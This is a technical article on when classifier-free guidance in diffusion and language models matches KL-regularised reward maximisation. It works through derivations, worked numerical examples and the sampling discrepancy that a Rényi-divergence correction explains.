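# Classifier-free guidance and KL-regularised reward maximisation: when they are equivalent

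## Guided sampling and reward-regularised training

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) steers a generative model while it samples. At every step, the model makes one prediction with a condition, such as a class label or a text prompt, and one without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, call CFG the dominant method of conditional sampling for text-to-image diffusion models.

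KL-regularised reward maximisation adjusts a reference model to raise its average reward while keeping its outputs statistically close to the original model's. The reward is a number scoring each output, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the outputs have moved from the reference model's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT, uses this objective.

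Guidance changes how a model samples without changing its weights, whereas reward maximisation changes the weights and then samples as usual. *Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) describes guidance as "secretly doing RLHF", and the formulas look similar. Checking this claim requires care because both procedures have several versions and papers on guidance define its main parameter differently.

### Adding noise and removing it

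A diffusion model generates data by running a process of corruption backwards. The forward process takes a data point x₀, say an image, and mixes in Gaussian noise in small steps until nothing recognisable remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps. There is no need to simulate them one by one, since a chain of Gaussian steps is itself Gaussian, and a single formula gives the sample at any noise level t:

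xₜ = aₜ x₀ + σₜ ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise, aₜ shrinks towards zero as t grows, and σₜ grows. Nothing here involves learning. The forward process only manufactures training examples, noisy images for which the added noise is on record. The network receives xₜ and t, and training minimises the squared error of its guess at ε.

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so no network can recover ε exactly. The best guess under squared error is the average noise given xₜ, and that average turns out to be a useful quantity. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the short proof that

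E[ε | xₜ = x] = −σₜ ∇ log pₜ(x).

Here pₜ is the density of the data after noising to level t. The score, ∇ log pₜ(x), points in the direction in which the log-density increases fastest at x. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the score is −x/σ², which points towards the mean and grows in magnitude with distance from it. Taking the gradient removes the density's normalising constant, so a network can learn the score even when the density can't be computed.

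The score is all that the reverse process needs. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the noise steps become infinitely small, so that the forward process becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE), dx = f dt + g dw, with a fixed drift f, a fixed noise strength g and random increments dw. Its reversal, which starts from pure noise and runs time backwards, is

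dx = [f − g² ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt + g dw.

There is also a deterministic version, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), with half the score term and no noise:

dx = [f − ½ g² ∇ log pₜ(x)] dt.

Individual samples take different paths under the two equations, but the distribution of x at each noise level is the same if the score is exact and the solver makes no error.

Practical samplers take finite steps. The DDPM sampler of Ho, Jain and Abbeel subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise, which is one way to discretise the reverse SDE. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced a deterministic counterpart, DDIM, in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. A DDIM step estimates the clean image from the predicted noise, then moves to the next lower noise level by adding back some of that same predicted noise, where DDPM would draw new noise. DDIM uses the same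 trained network and produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, describe it as Euler's method, the simplest numerical method, applied to the ODE.

### From a classifier to no classifier

To draw images of a chosen class, one can give the network the label c as a further input, and it then learns the conditional score ∇ log pₜ(x|c). Bayes' rule offers a second route:

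∇ log pₜ(x|c) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(c|x).

The last term is the gradient of a classifier that reads noisy images. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained such a classifier and added its gradient, multiplied by a scale s, to the model's score, a method called classifier guidance. They found that s = 1 was too weak in practice, although by Bayes' rule it should be exactly right for a model without labels. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50% at s = 1, but the images did not look like that class. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones, was 33.0, worse than the 26.2 the same model scored without guidance. At s = 10, the FID fell to 12.0.

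Multiplying the gradient by s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, because s ∇ log p = ∇ log pˢ. Guidance therefore favours images for which this probability is highest. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that s is precisely an inverse temperature on the classifier only if pˢ is renormalised over all the labels. The renormalising factor depends on the image, so its gradient would add a term that guidance leaves out.

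Guidance also helps a model that already has the label as input. The FID of Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional model fell from 10.9 without guidance to 4.6 at s = 1, then rose to 9.1 at s = 10. Stronger guidance increased fidelity but reduced diversity, with recall (the share of real images that lie within the range of the generated ones) falling from 0.63 without guidance to 0.52 at s = 1 and 0.32 at s = 10.

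The classifier was a nuisance. It had to work on noisy images, so nobody could plug in an existing one. Following a classifier's gradient also resembles an adversarial attack on it, which made the gains on classifier-based metrics a little suspicious. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of it by reading Bayes' rule the other way:

∇ log pₜ(c|x) = ∇ log pₜ(x|c) − ∇ log pₜ(x).

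The gradient of the classifier is the difference between two scores, and a single network can supply both. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced the condition with a null token at random, so that the network learned to predict with and without it. Dropping the condition 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well; 50% was worse. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler uses the guided score

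(1−γ) ∇ log pₜ(x) + γ ∇ log pₜ(x|c)

wherever the ordinary score would stand in the SDE or the ODE. The number γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 1 this is plain conditional sampling, and above 1 the combination overshoots the conditional score, moving further from the unconditional one. If one component of the score is 1.0 without the condition and 1.5 with it, then γ = 3 gives −2 × 1.0 + 3 × 1.5 = 2.5. The same number comes from starting at 1.5 and adding the difference of 0.5 twice, so it is often convenient to write η = γ − 1 for the extra guidance.

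On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, Ho and Salimans obtained their best FID, 1.55, at γ = 1.1, compared with 1.80 with no extra guidance and 26.2 at γ = 5. The Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier assigns confidently to one class, rose from 54 with no extra guidance to 260 at γ = 5. The best γ therefore depends heavily on the metric. Ho and Salimans's samples also show oversaturated colour, a common side effect of strong guidance. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), a study of the ODE sampler, still lists this side effect.

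With exact scores, the guided score at noise level t is the gradient of the logarithm of

pₜ(x|c)^γ pₜ(x)^(1−γ) = pₜ(x|c) × [pₜ(x|c) / pₜ(x)]^(γ−1).

*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) uses the right-hand form, which makes it easy to see that guidance reweights the conditional density by how much more likely the noisy sample is with the condition than without it. A trained network satisfies this only approximately. Ho and Salimans pointed out that its two outputs are unconstrained vector fields, so their difference need not be the gradient of a classifier or any other function.

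The formula carries over to language models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such a model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Guidance runs the model with and without the prompt c, then adds (1−γ) times the unconditional logits to γ times the conditional ones. Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant that the softmax cancels, so each token's weight becomes p(token|c)^γ p(token)^(1−γ). For example, if two tokens both have probability 0.4 with the prompt, but 0.2 and 0.4 without it, then at γ = 2 their weights are 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8 and 0.4²/0.4 = 0.4, so the first is now twice as likely as the second.

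### One scale for all papers

Some papers report γ itself and others report only the extra guidance, γ − 1, sometimes using the same letter. For example, w = 3 means γ = 4 in Ho and Salimans but γ = 3 in Moufad and colleagues.

| Work | Its symbol | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol, guiding an unconditional model | s | γ = s |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, guiding a conditional model | s | γ = 1 + s |
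| Ho and Salimans | w | γ = 1 + w |
| Bradley and Nakkiran | γ | γ |
| Luo | ω | γ = ω |
| Moufad and colleagues | w | γ = w |
| *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* | ω | γ = ω |

The two rows for classifier guidance assume that the classifier is exact, in which case its gradient equals the difference of the two scores.

### The reward objective and its solution

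Let q(x) be the reference model's distribution for a given condition, r(x) the reward, and p(x) the distribution of the model in training. The objective is to choose p so as to maximise

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)].

E_p means the average over samples from p. The coefficient β > 0 sets the weight of the divergence penalty, so a smaller β gives reward more relative weight.

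This problem has an exact solution, and finding it takes only algebra. Put both terms under one average:

J(p) = −β E_p[log p(x) − log( q(x) exp(r(x)/β) )].

The product q(x) exp(r(x)/β) does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it, which defines a proper distribution:

p★(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Substituting gives

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p★).

Z does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The unique maximiser is therefore p★, the KL-optimal distribution, and the maximum is β log Z.

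Suppose that there are only three possible outputs, A, B and C.

| Output | Reference q | Reward r | q × exp(r) | p★ at β = 1 | p★ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

At β = 1 the weights sum to Z = 2.793. The optimum has an average reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323, so J = 1.027, which equals log 2.793 as expected. The reference has zero divergence but an average reward of only 0.7, so J = 0.7. Always producing C gives the full reward of 2 but a divergence of log 5 = 1.609, so J = 0.391. Halving β moves the optimum most of the way towards always producing C.

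Any procedure whose samples follow p★ solves the problem, whether or not it changes the model's weights. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole review on this point, treating p★ (with α for β) as the common target of methods that steer a diffusion model during sampling.

The order of the two distributions inside the KL divergence matters. In KL(p‖q) the average runs over the new model's own samples, so abandoning an output that the reference often produces has a finite cost. That is the order in RLHF. The opposite, KL(q‖p), averages over the reference's samples and becomes infinite as soon as p rules out anything that q can produce. Maximising E_p[r(x)] − β KL(q‖p) leads to

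p(x) = β q(x) / (λ − r(x)),

with the constant λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. The exponential has gone. For the three outputs at β = 1 the answer is 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566, with more weight on A and C than before and less on B. A claim that guidance solves "the" KL-regularised problem is incomplete until it specifies the order.

Luo's claim concerns training a generator that makes an image in one step, with the KL penalty summed over all noise levels instead of applied to finished images. Ordinary guided sampling most closely resembles KL-regularised reward maximisation at zero noise, where the guided score belongs to p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), which has the form of a reference distribution multiplied by an exponentiated reward. But a sampler starts at high noise and follows guided scores computed separately at each level on the way down, and Moufad and colleagues ask whether those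 scores belong to the noising of any single distribution. Their question bears on whether guided sampling draws from a KL-optimal distribution at all and, if so, for which reward.

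## The distribution on which the two methods agree

Take the conditional model p(x|c) as the reference, and let the reward be the log-ratio

r(x) = log p(x|c) − log p(x),

which is positive for samples that the condition makes more likely and negative for samples that it makes less likely. The KL-optimal distribution is the reference multiplied by exp(r/β), so

p★(x) ∝ p(x|c) × [p(x|c) / p(x)]^(1/β) = p(x|c)^(1+1/β) p(x)^(−1/β).

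With γ = 1 + 1/β, this is p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), the distribution whose score is the guided score at zero noise. *MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls it the gamma-powered distribution. The extra guidance η equals 1/β, so halving the KL penalty weight β doubles η.

The derivation needs the normalising sum Z to be finite, a condition that *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states explicitly. This condition always holds for a finite set of classes, because the unconditional density is a mixture that includes the term p(c) p(x|c), so the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) cannot exceed 1/p(c).

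### Two values of β for one γ

The same distribution also comes from a different starting point. Let the reference be the unconditional model p(x), and let the reward be log p(c|x), the log-probability that a perfect classifier would give to the condition. Then

p★(x) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^(1/β) ∝ p(x|c)^(1/β) p(x)^(1−1/β),

where the second step uses Bayes' rule and drops p(c), which does not depend on x. Now γ = 1/β.

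At β = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and sampling from the optimum is ordinary conditional sampling. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues for this view of reward training in language models, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) identifies the reference model as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood of the evidence. Guidance at γ = 3 is then equivalent to conditioning on three observations of c that are independent given the sample.

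So β = 1 means γ = 2 under one derivation and γ = 1 under the other. There is no conflict, because the two objectives differ only in scale and by a constant. Write π for the distribution to be chosen. The definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(π‖p(·|c)) = KL(π‖p(·)) − E_π[r],

and substituting this into the objective with the conditional reference gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖p(·|c)) = (1+β) E_π[r] − β KL(π‖p(·)).

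Dividing the objective by 1 + β does not change the optimum, because only the ratio of the reward to the KL coefficient matters, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes. The resulting objective has the unconditional reference and the KL coefficient β/(1+β), whose inverse is 1 + 1/β. The rewards r(x) and log p(c|x) differ only by log p(c), which does not depend on x.

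| Guidance scale γ | β, conditional reference | β, unconditional reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 2 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.25 |

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that an improvement in reward is meaningful only relative to a reference distribution. Similarly, a reported value of β determines the strength of guidance only if the reference is also stated. The unconditional reference also covers guidance scales between 0 and 1, where samples follow the condition less closely than in plain conditional sampling.

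A small example confirms the agreement. Let the condition have probability p(c) = 0.2, and let there be three possible outputs.

| Output | p(x) | p(x\|c) | Ratio | p(c\|x) | Gamma-powered, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.463 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.500 |

Multiplying p(x|c) by the ratio and normalising gives the last column, as does multiplying p(x) by the square of p(c|x) and normalising. Output B is the most likely under the condition, but C has a higher probability than B in the last column because C is rarer in general and so more distinctive of the condition.

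### What Diff-Instruct++ proves

Luo's statement that guidance is RLHF in disguise rests on a theorem about distillation, the training of a fast generator to imitate a slow diffusion model. Nobody can write down the density of a one-step generator's outputs, and the score of clean images is hard to estimate because they lie close to a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. Luo therefore measures divergence after adding noise. If πₜ is the distribution of the generator's outputs noised to level t, the penalty is the integral KL divergence

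∫ w(t) KL(πₜ‖pₜ(·|c)) dt,

with a weight w(t) for each level. The reward has the same form: the log-ratio log pₜ(xₜ|c) − log pₜ(xₜ) of the noised image, integrated over levels with the same weights. Since xₜ is random for a given clean image, the reward of that image is an average over the added noise.

The theorem follows from differentiating both parts. At level t, the reward pushes a noisy sample along the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. The penalty pushes it along β times the difference between the conditional score and the generator's own score. Leaving out w(t), the total push is

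β { ∇ log pₜ(x|c) + (1/β) [∇ log pₜ(x|c) − ∇ log pₜ(x)] − ∇ log πₜ(x) }.

The first two terms in the braces are the guided score at γ = 1 + 1/β. Distilling a diffusion model with its guided score instead of its conditional score therefore gives exactly the gradient of a reward objective (Luo, Theorem 3.4). This holds at every point in training, not only at the optimum.

Luo's own proof takes another route. It considers a single noise level, finds the optimal distribution there, and takes its score. That distribution is pₜ★, proportional to pₜ(x|c)^γ pₜ(x)^(1−γ). The proof then integrates over noise levels. This is harmless for the gradient but misleading about the optimum. Applying the identity J = β log Z − β KL(p‖p★) at each level shows that the full objective equals a constant minus

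β ∫ w(t) KL(πₜ‖pₜ★) dt.

The integral would be zero only if the generator matched every pₜ★ at once. But the generator's noisy distributions cannot vary independently, because they are all noised versions of the same clean outputs.

A one-dimensional Gaussian example shows the clash. Let the unconditional data have mean zero and variance 4, the conditional data mean zero and variance 1, and let γ = 2. For clean data, the gamma-powered distribution has inverse variance 2/1 − 1/4 = 1.75, so its variance is 0.571. Adding noise of variance 1 raises the unconditional variance to 5 and the conditional variance to 2. The target at this noise level has inverse variance 2/2 − 1/5 = 0.8, so its variance is 1.25. A generator that matched the clean target would instead have variance 1.571 after the noise is added. If training weighted the two levels equally, the best generator would have a clean variance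 of 0.528 and match neither target.

The theorem shows that guided distillation follows the gradient of a KL-regularised reward objective, with an unusual penalty and a reward built from the reference model. It does not show that training ends at the gamma-powered distribution of clean images. Nor does it support Luo's further conclusion that sampling with guidance performs RLHF at inference time, because the theorem's gradient is with respect to a generator's weights, and guided sampling does not train a generator.

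Later work on distillation has tested the division into reward and penalty. *IB-Flow* (2026) writes the training gradient as a matching term, which compares the teacher's conditional prediction with the student's, plus a guidance term. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) finds that the guidance term drives the improvement, while the matching term mainly keeps training stable. In its experiments, replacing the matching term with a constraint on the mean and variance of the generator's outputs also prevented collapse, although matching worked better. The two terms thus resemble a reward and a regulariser. However, a constraint on mean and variance is not a KL divergence, so the exponential formula no longer describes the optimum. *IB-Flow* also lets the two terms use different noise levels, in which case they no longer add up to one guided score.

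### Training towards the same target

Other methods fine-tune a model so that plain sampling will produce the gamma-powered distribution. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, do this for autoregressive image models, which write an image as a sequence of tokens and so have likelihoods that are easy to compute. Their method, CCA, begins with a classification task: given an image and a label, decide whether they belong together or whether the label came from another image in the batch. The logit of the best possible classifier is

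log [p(x,c) / (p(x) p(c))] = log p(x|c) − log p(x),

which is the log-ratio reward. Chen and colleagues do not train a separate classifier. They set the logit equal to β log [p_θ(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)], where p_θ is the model in training and p_ref is a frozen copy of the original. Learning to classify then changes the image model itself, and solving for p_θ gives p_ref(x|c) [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(1/β).

This product does not sum to one, so no model's distribution can equal it. Chen and colleagues therefore weight the mismatched pairs by λ, which subtracts log λ from the optimal logit. The correct λ depends on the normalising constant for each condition and is hard to estimate, so they tune a single value by hand.

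Li and colleagues reach the same optimum without λ. They adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In their version the preferred item is an image of the target class and the rejected item is an image of a randomly chosen class. Consider any two images x₁ and x₂. The pair appears with x₁ preferred in proportion to p(x₁|c) p(x₂), and with x₂ preferred in proportion to p(x₂|c) p(x₁). The loss depends only on the difference in reward between the two images, and the best difference is the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies:

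r(x₁) − r(x₂) = log [p(x₁|c)/p(x₁)] − log [p(x₂|c)/p(x₂)].

Since this holds for every pair, the reward is the log-ratio plus a constant, and normalisation removes the constant. Theorem 4 of *MCLR* states the resulting optimum, which is also CCA's when λ has the correct value:

p★(x) ∝ p_ref(x|c) [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(1/β).

If the frozen model has learned the data perfectly, the optimum is the gamma-powered distribution with γ = 1 + 1/β. If it hasn't, the optimum can be more useful. For example, if the model has drifted towards the unconditional distribution, so that p_ref(x|c) is proportional to p(x|c)^(1−1/β) p(x)^(1/β), the powers cancel and the optimum is the true conditional distribution p(x|c). The reward then corrects a model that depends too weakly on its labels. A real model may not err in this particular way.

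With unlimited data and model capacity, both methods would reach the same optimum, but actual training can stop far from it. Chen and colleagues fix β at 0.02, which corresponds to γ = 51 under the formula, yet they compare their images with guided ones at γ = 4. They train for one epoch and find that adjusting λ controls the results more predictably than adjusting β. In diffusion models, both methods must also replace the likelihood with the ELBO, a computable bound on it, which introduces a further gap.

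### Rare conditions

The density ratio is bounded by 1/p(c), so it can be large when a condition is rare. It never exceeds 2 for a class that makes up half the data, but it can reach 1,000 for a class that makes up a thousandth of the data. Li and colleagues point out that raising the ratio to a power can make the learned distribution degenerate if p(x) is close to zero while p(x|c) is not.

A large ratio does harm only if it varies within the class, because normalisation cancels a constant factor. Suppose that 99% of a class's images fall in a region where the ratio is 1, and 1% fall in a region that no other class occupies. At γ = 2, if the class makes up half the data, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the second region receives 2% of the samples. If the class makes up a thousandth of the data, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the second region receives 91%. A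 single β therefore has very different effects on common and rare conditions. Model errors add to the problem, because the ratio divides by a density that the model has learned from few examples.

### Any two distributions have a log-ratio

A serious objection to the correspondence is that any distribution p is KL-optimal for some reward, provided it produces only outputs that the reference q can produce. If the reward is β log [p(x)/q(x)], the KL-optimal distribution is q × (p/q) = p. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) uses this fact to treat every fine-tuned language model as the solution of a KL-constrained reinforcement learning problem, however it was trained. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) carries out the substitution and recovers the fine-tuned model it started from. By the same argument, an image model damaged until it produces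 only blurred pictures is optimal for a reward that favours blur. Showing that guidance maximises *some* regularised reward therefore does not distinguish it from other ways of altering the model.

The objection applies in full at γ = 1. With the unconditional model as reference and the log-ratio as reward, β = 1 returns the conditional model that defined the reward. The equivalence is slightly more informative at other values of γ, because the reward stays fixed while only β changes. An arbitrary family of distributions would usually need a different reward for each member. For each γ above 1, the gamma-powered distribution has the highest average log-ratio of all distributions at the same KL divergence from p(x|c). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* similarly notes that the implicit reward in its own training method changes as the model learns, so the identity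 does not show that training maximises any fixed reward.

The claim would be much more informative if the reward had a meaning independent of the generator. *MIRO* (2025) comes close to this. It trains an image generator with reward scores as part of the condition, then guides from a low score towards a high one. The difference between the predictions for the two scores approximates the gradient of log [p(high score|x) / p(low score|x)]. The scores have a meaning outside the generator, but guidance steers towards a higher ratio of these probabilities, which is not the same as a higher score.

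For ordinary prompts, Luo's experiments suggest that the log-ratio agrees only partly with what people want. One generator, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, was trained with ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences, as an additional reward. Raising γ from 1.5 to 4.5 left its ImageReward score almost unchanged (0.46 and 0.45) and lowered a separate aesthetic score from 5.44 to 5.30. Its CLIP score, which measures agreement between image and text, rose from 30.33 to 31.00, as expected from a reward for being distinctive of the prompt. In a second generator, with γ fixed at 4.5, adding ImageReward to the objective raised the ImageReward score from 0.74 to 1.24, so the log-ratio had left that score well below what the generator could reach.

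If a sampler reached the optimum, the claim would also be testable, even with the log-ratio as the reward, because the correspondence would predict how often each output appears. In the example with three outputs, guided sampling at γ = 2 should produce A in 3.7% of samples, B in 46.3% and C in 50%. Ordinary guided diffusion sampling does not in general match the predicted frequencies, even with exact scores.

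## Why the guided sampler draws from a different distribution

Guided sampling misses the predicted frequencies because it applies the gamma power after adding noise instead of before. The gamma-powered distribution describes clean images. To draw from it, a diffusion sampler would have to follow the scores of its noised versions, which are obtained by applying the power first and then adding noise. Guidance starts from two distributions that already contain noise, pₜ(x|c) and pₜ(x), and applies the power separately at each noise level. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) write in *What does guidance do?* that adding noise and reweighting by the condition "do not commute". The two orders are guaranteed to give the same distribution only at zero noise, where the sampler stops.

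### Averages of powers and powers of averages

Up to a constant, the gamma-powered distribution is p(x₀) p(c|x₀)^γ, where p(c|x₀) is the perfect classifier's probability for the clean image x₀. Adding noise means summing over all the clean images that could have produced a given noisy image xₜ. This gives

pₜ★(xₜ) ∝ pₜ(xₜ) E[p(c|x₀)^γ | xₜ].

The average runs over the completions of xₜ, the clean images it could still become, weighted by their probability under the unconditional model. Guidance follows the score of a different density:

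pₜ(xₜ) pₜ(c|xₜ)^γ = pₜ(xₜ) E[p(c|x₀) | xₜ]^γ.

The two sides are equal because the classifier's probability for a noisy image is itself an average over completions. So the correct density contains an average of powers, whereas guidance uses a power of an average, a comparison that Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, also draw. (Guidance in language models has a similar problem, with the continuations of a partial text in place of the completions.)

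Guidance gives too little weight to noisy images that could still turn into either a very good or a very bad example of the condition. Suppose noisy image A has two equally likely completions, with classifier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while every completion of noisy image B has a probability of 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so at γ = 2 guidance gives each image a weight of 0.5² = 0.25. The correct weight is the average of the squared probabilities, which is also 0.25 for B but (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 for A. At γ = 3 guidance gives both images a weight of 0.125, which is again correct for B, but the correct weight for A is 0.365.

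### The missing Rényi term

Moufad and colleagues express the discrepancy as a Rényi divergence, a measure of how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q. Its order is a number, here γ, and for γ > 1 the definition is

R(P‖Q) = 1/(γ−1) × log E_Q[(P/Q)^γ].

As γ approaches 1, it becomes the ordinary KL divergence. Let P be the distribution of completions with the condition, p(x₀|xₜ, c), and let Q be the distribution without it, p(x₀|xₜ). A noisy image carries no information about c beyond what the clean image already gives, so Bayes' rule reduces the ratio P/Q to p(c|x₀)/pₜ(c|xₜ). Substituting this into the definition gives

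exp[(γ−1) R(xₜ)] = E[p(c|x₀)^γ | xₜ] / E[p(c|x₀) | xₜ]^γ.

This is exactly the factor by which the correct density differs from the one guidance uses. Taking logarithms and then gradients yields Proposition 1 of Moufad and colleagues:

∇ log pₜ★(x) = guided score + (γ−1) ∇R(x).

The last term, the Rényi correction, pushes a sample towards noisy images where the condition most changes which completions are likely. At γ = 2, R is log(0.41/0.25) = 0.49 for image A and zero for image B. Moufad and colleagues describe the correction as a repulsive force because it keeps samples from crowding together. In their one-dimensional test, guided samples generated without the correction collapsed onto a single mode and missed other regions of substantial probability.

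The correction fades as the noise does. At a low noise level σ, the completions of xₜ all lie within a distance of about σ, so the classifier's probability hardly varies among them. A second-order expansion gives

R(x) ≈ ½ γ σ² ‖∇ log p(c|x)‖²,

which shrinks in proportion to σ². Proposition 2 of Moufad and colleagues establishes the same rate for the gradient of R. Their proof notes that a little noise changes the score of a smooth density by an amount of order σ². This applies to the conditional, unconditional and gamma-powered densities alike, and at zero noise the guided score is exactly right, so the error at noise level σ is also of order σ². The proof requires strictly positive densities with well-behaved third derivatives. Image distributions concentrated near a thin surface need not meet these conditions.

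A nearly correct score at the end of sampling does not undo earlier errors, because by then the sample has settled near one mode and the last steps move it only a short distance. Moufad and colleagues therefore use strong guidance only at low noise levels in their sampler, which repeatedly adds a little noise to a finished sample and removes it again.

### A case with an exact answer

Bradley and Nakkiran found an example with sampling equations that one can solve by hand. The unconditional data follow N(0, 2), a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2, and the conditional data follow N(0, 1). The gamma-powered distribution is then a Gaussian with variance 2/(γ+1), which is 0.5 at γ = 3.

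Adding noise of variance t raises both data variances by t, so the guided score is

−x [γ/(1+t) − (γ−1)/(2+t)].

At γ = 3 and t = 1, the bracket is 0.833. The correct score at that noise level comes from a Gaussian with variance 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the bracket should be 0.667. Guidance therefore pulls samples towards zero 25% too strongly. The excess is about 6% at t = 0.1 and less than 1% at t = 0.01, consistent with Proposition 2.

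As in the Gaussian example for distillation, the guided densities are not noised versions of any single distribution. The guided density here has variance 0.5 at t = 0, which noising would raise to 1.5 at t = 1, but the guided density at t = 1 has variance 1.2. Moufad and colleagues prove that the guided densities have this property for every γ > 1 in a similar Gaussian example.

For the deterministic sampler, DDIM, the ODE is

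dx/dt = ½ x [γ/(1+t) − (γ−1)/(2+t)].

Under the deterministic sampler, xₜ stays proportional to the square root of (1+t)^γ (2+t)^(1−γ). Running it from noise of very large variance down to t = 0 gives a Gaussian with variance 2^(1−γ). The stochastic sampler, DDPM, adds fresh noise at each step, and its output has variance (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ−1).

All of these outputs are Gaussians with mean zero, so each is the gamma-powered distribution for some guidance scale. That scale is the γ for which 2/(γ+1) equals the output's variance. With the conditional model as reference, the KL coefficient is then β = 1/(γ−1). The table shows results for sampling at γ = 3.

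| Distribution | Variance | Effective γ | Effective β | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-powered target | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DDPM output | 0.3875 | 4.16 | 0.32 | 0.015 |
| DDIM output | 0.25 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.097 |

In this example, both guided samplers do solve a KL-regularised reward problem, but with a weaker penalty than their guidance scale implies. The mismatch grows quickly. At γ = 10 the nominal β is 0.111, while the effective value is 0.059 for DDPM and 0.001 for DDIM. (In one sentence Bradley and Nakkiran give the DDPM variance at large γ as about twice the target's, but by their formulas it is about half.)

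With guidance, the SDE and ODE samplers produce different distributions, and neither matches the target. Without guidance, they would produce the same distribution, but this equivalence holds only if the score at each noise level is that of the distribution the samples follow at that level. Guided samples no longer follow the density whose score is used, so the two outputs differ. Bradley and Nakkiran acknowledge that the two often look alike in practice. In a test with three clusters at γ = 3, wider clusters made the outputs more similar, which suggests that overlap between classes reduces the difference.

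For the deterministic sampler, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* derives an exact formula that is not limited to Gaussians. The output density is the gamma-powered density multiplied by

exp{ −½ γ(γ−1) ∫ g² ‖∇ log pₜ(x|c) − ∇ log pₜ(x)‖² dt }

and then normalised. The integral follows the path that the sampler takes to reach a given output, and g is the noise strength from the SDE. For γ > 1, outputs lose weight if their paths run through regions where the two scores differ widely. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the target is proportional to exp(−x²), and the path factor works out as another exp(−x²). Their product is exp(−2x²), a Gaussian with variance 0.25, as in the table.

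### When no value of β fits

A smaller β fully explains the sampler's output in the Gaussian example, but not in a second example from Bradley and Nakkiran. In that example, the data form two equally common clusters, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the condition selects the left one. A perfect classifier gives the left cluster a probability above 99.7% everywhere below x = −1, a region that contains about 98% of that cluster. The log-ratio reward is almost flat there, so the KL-optimal distribution stays close to N(−3, 1) for any ordinary β.

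Bradley and Nakkiran sampled this example using exact scores. DDPM with guidance produced a cluster with a shifted mean. DDIM also shifted the mean, but its output was lopsided rather than Gaussian. Neither output is a rescaled version of the target or matches the KL-optimal distribution for a different ordinary β.

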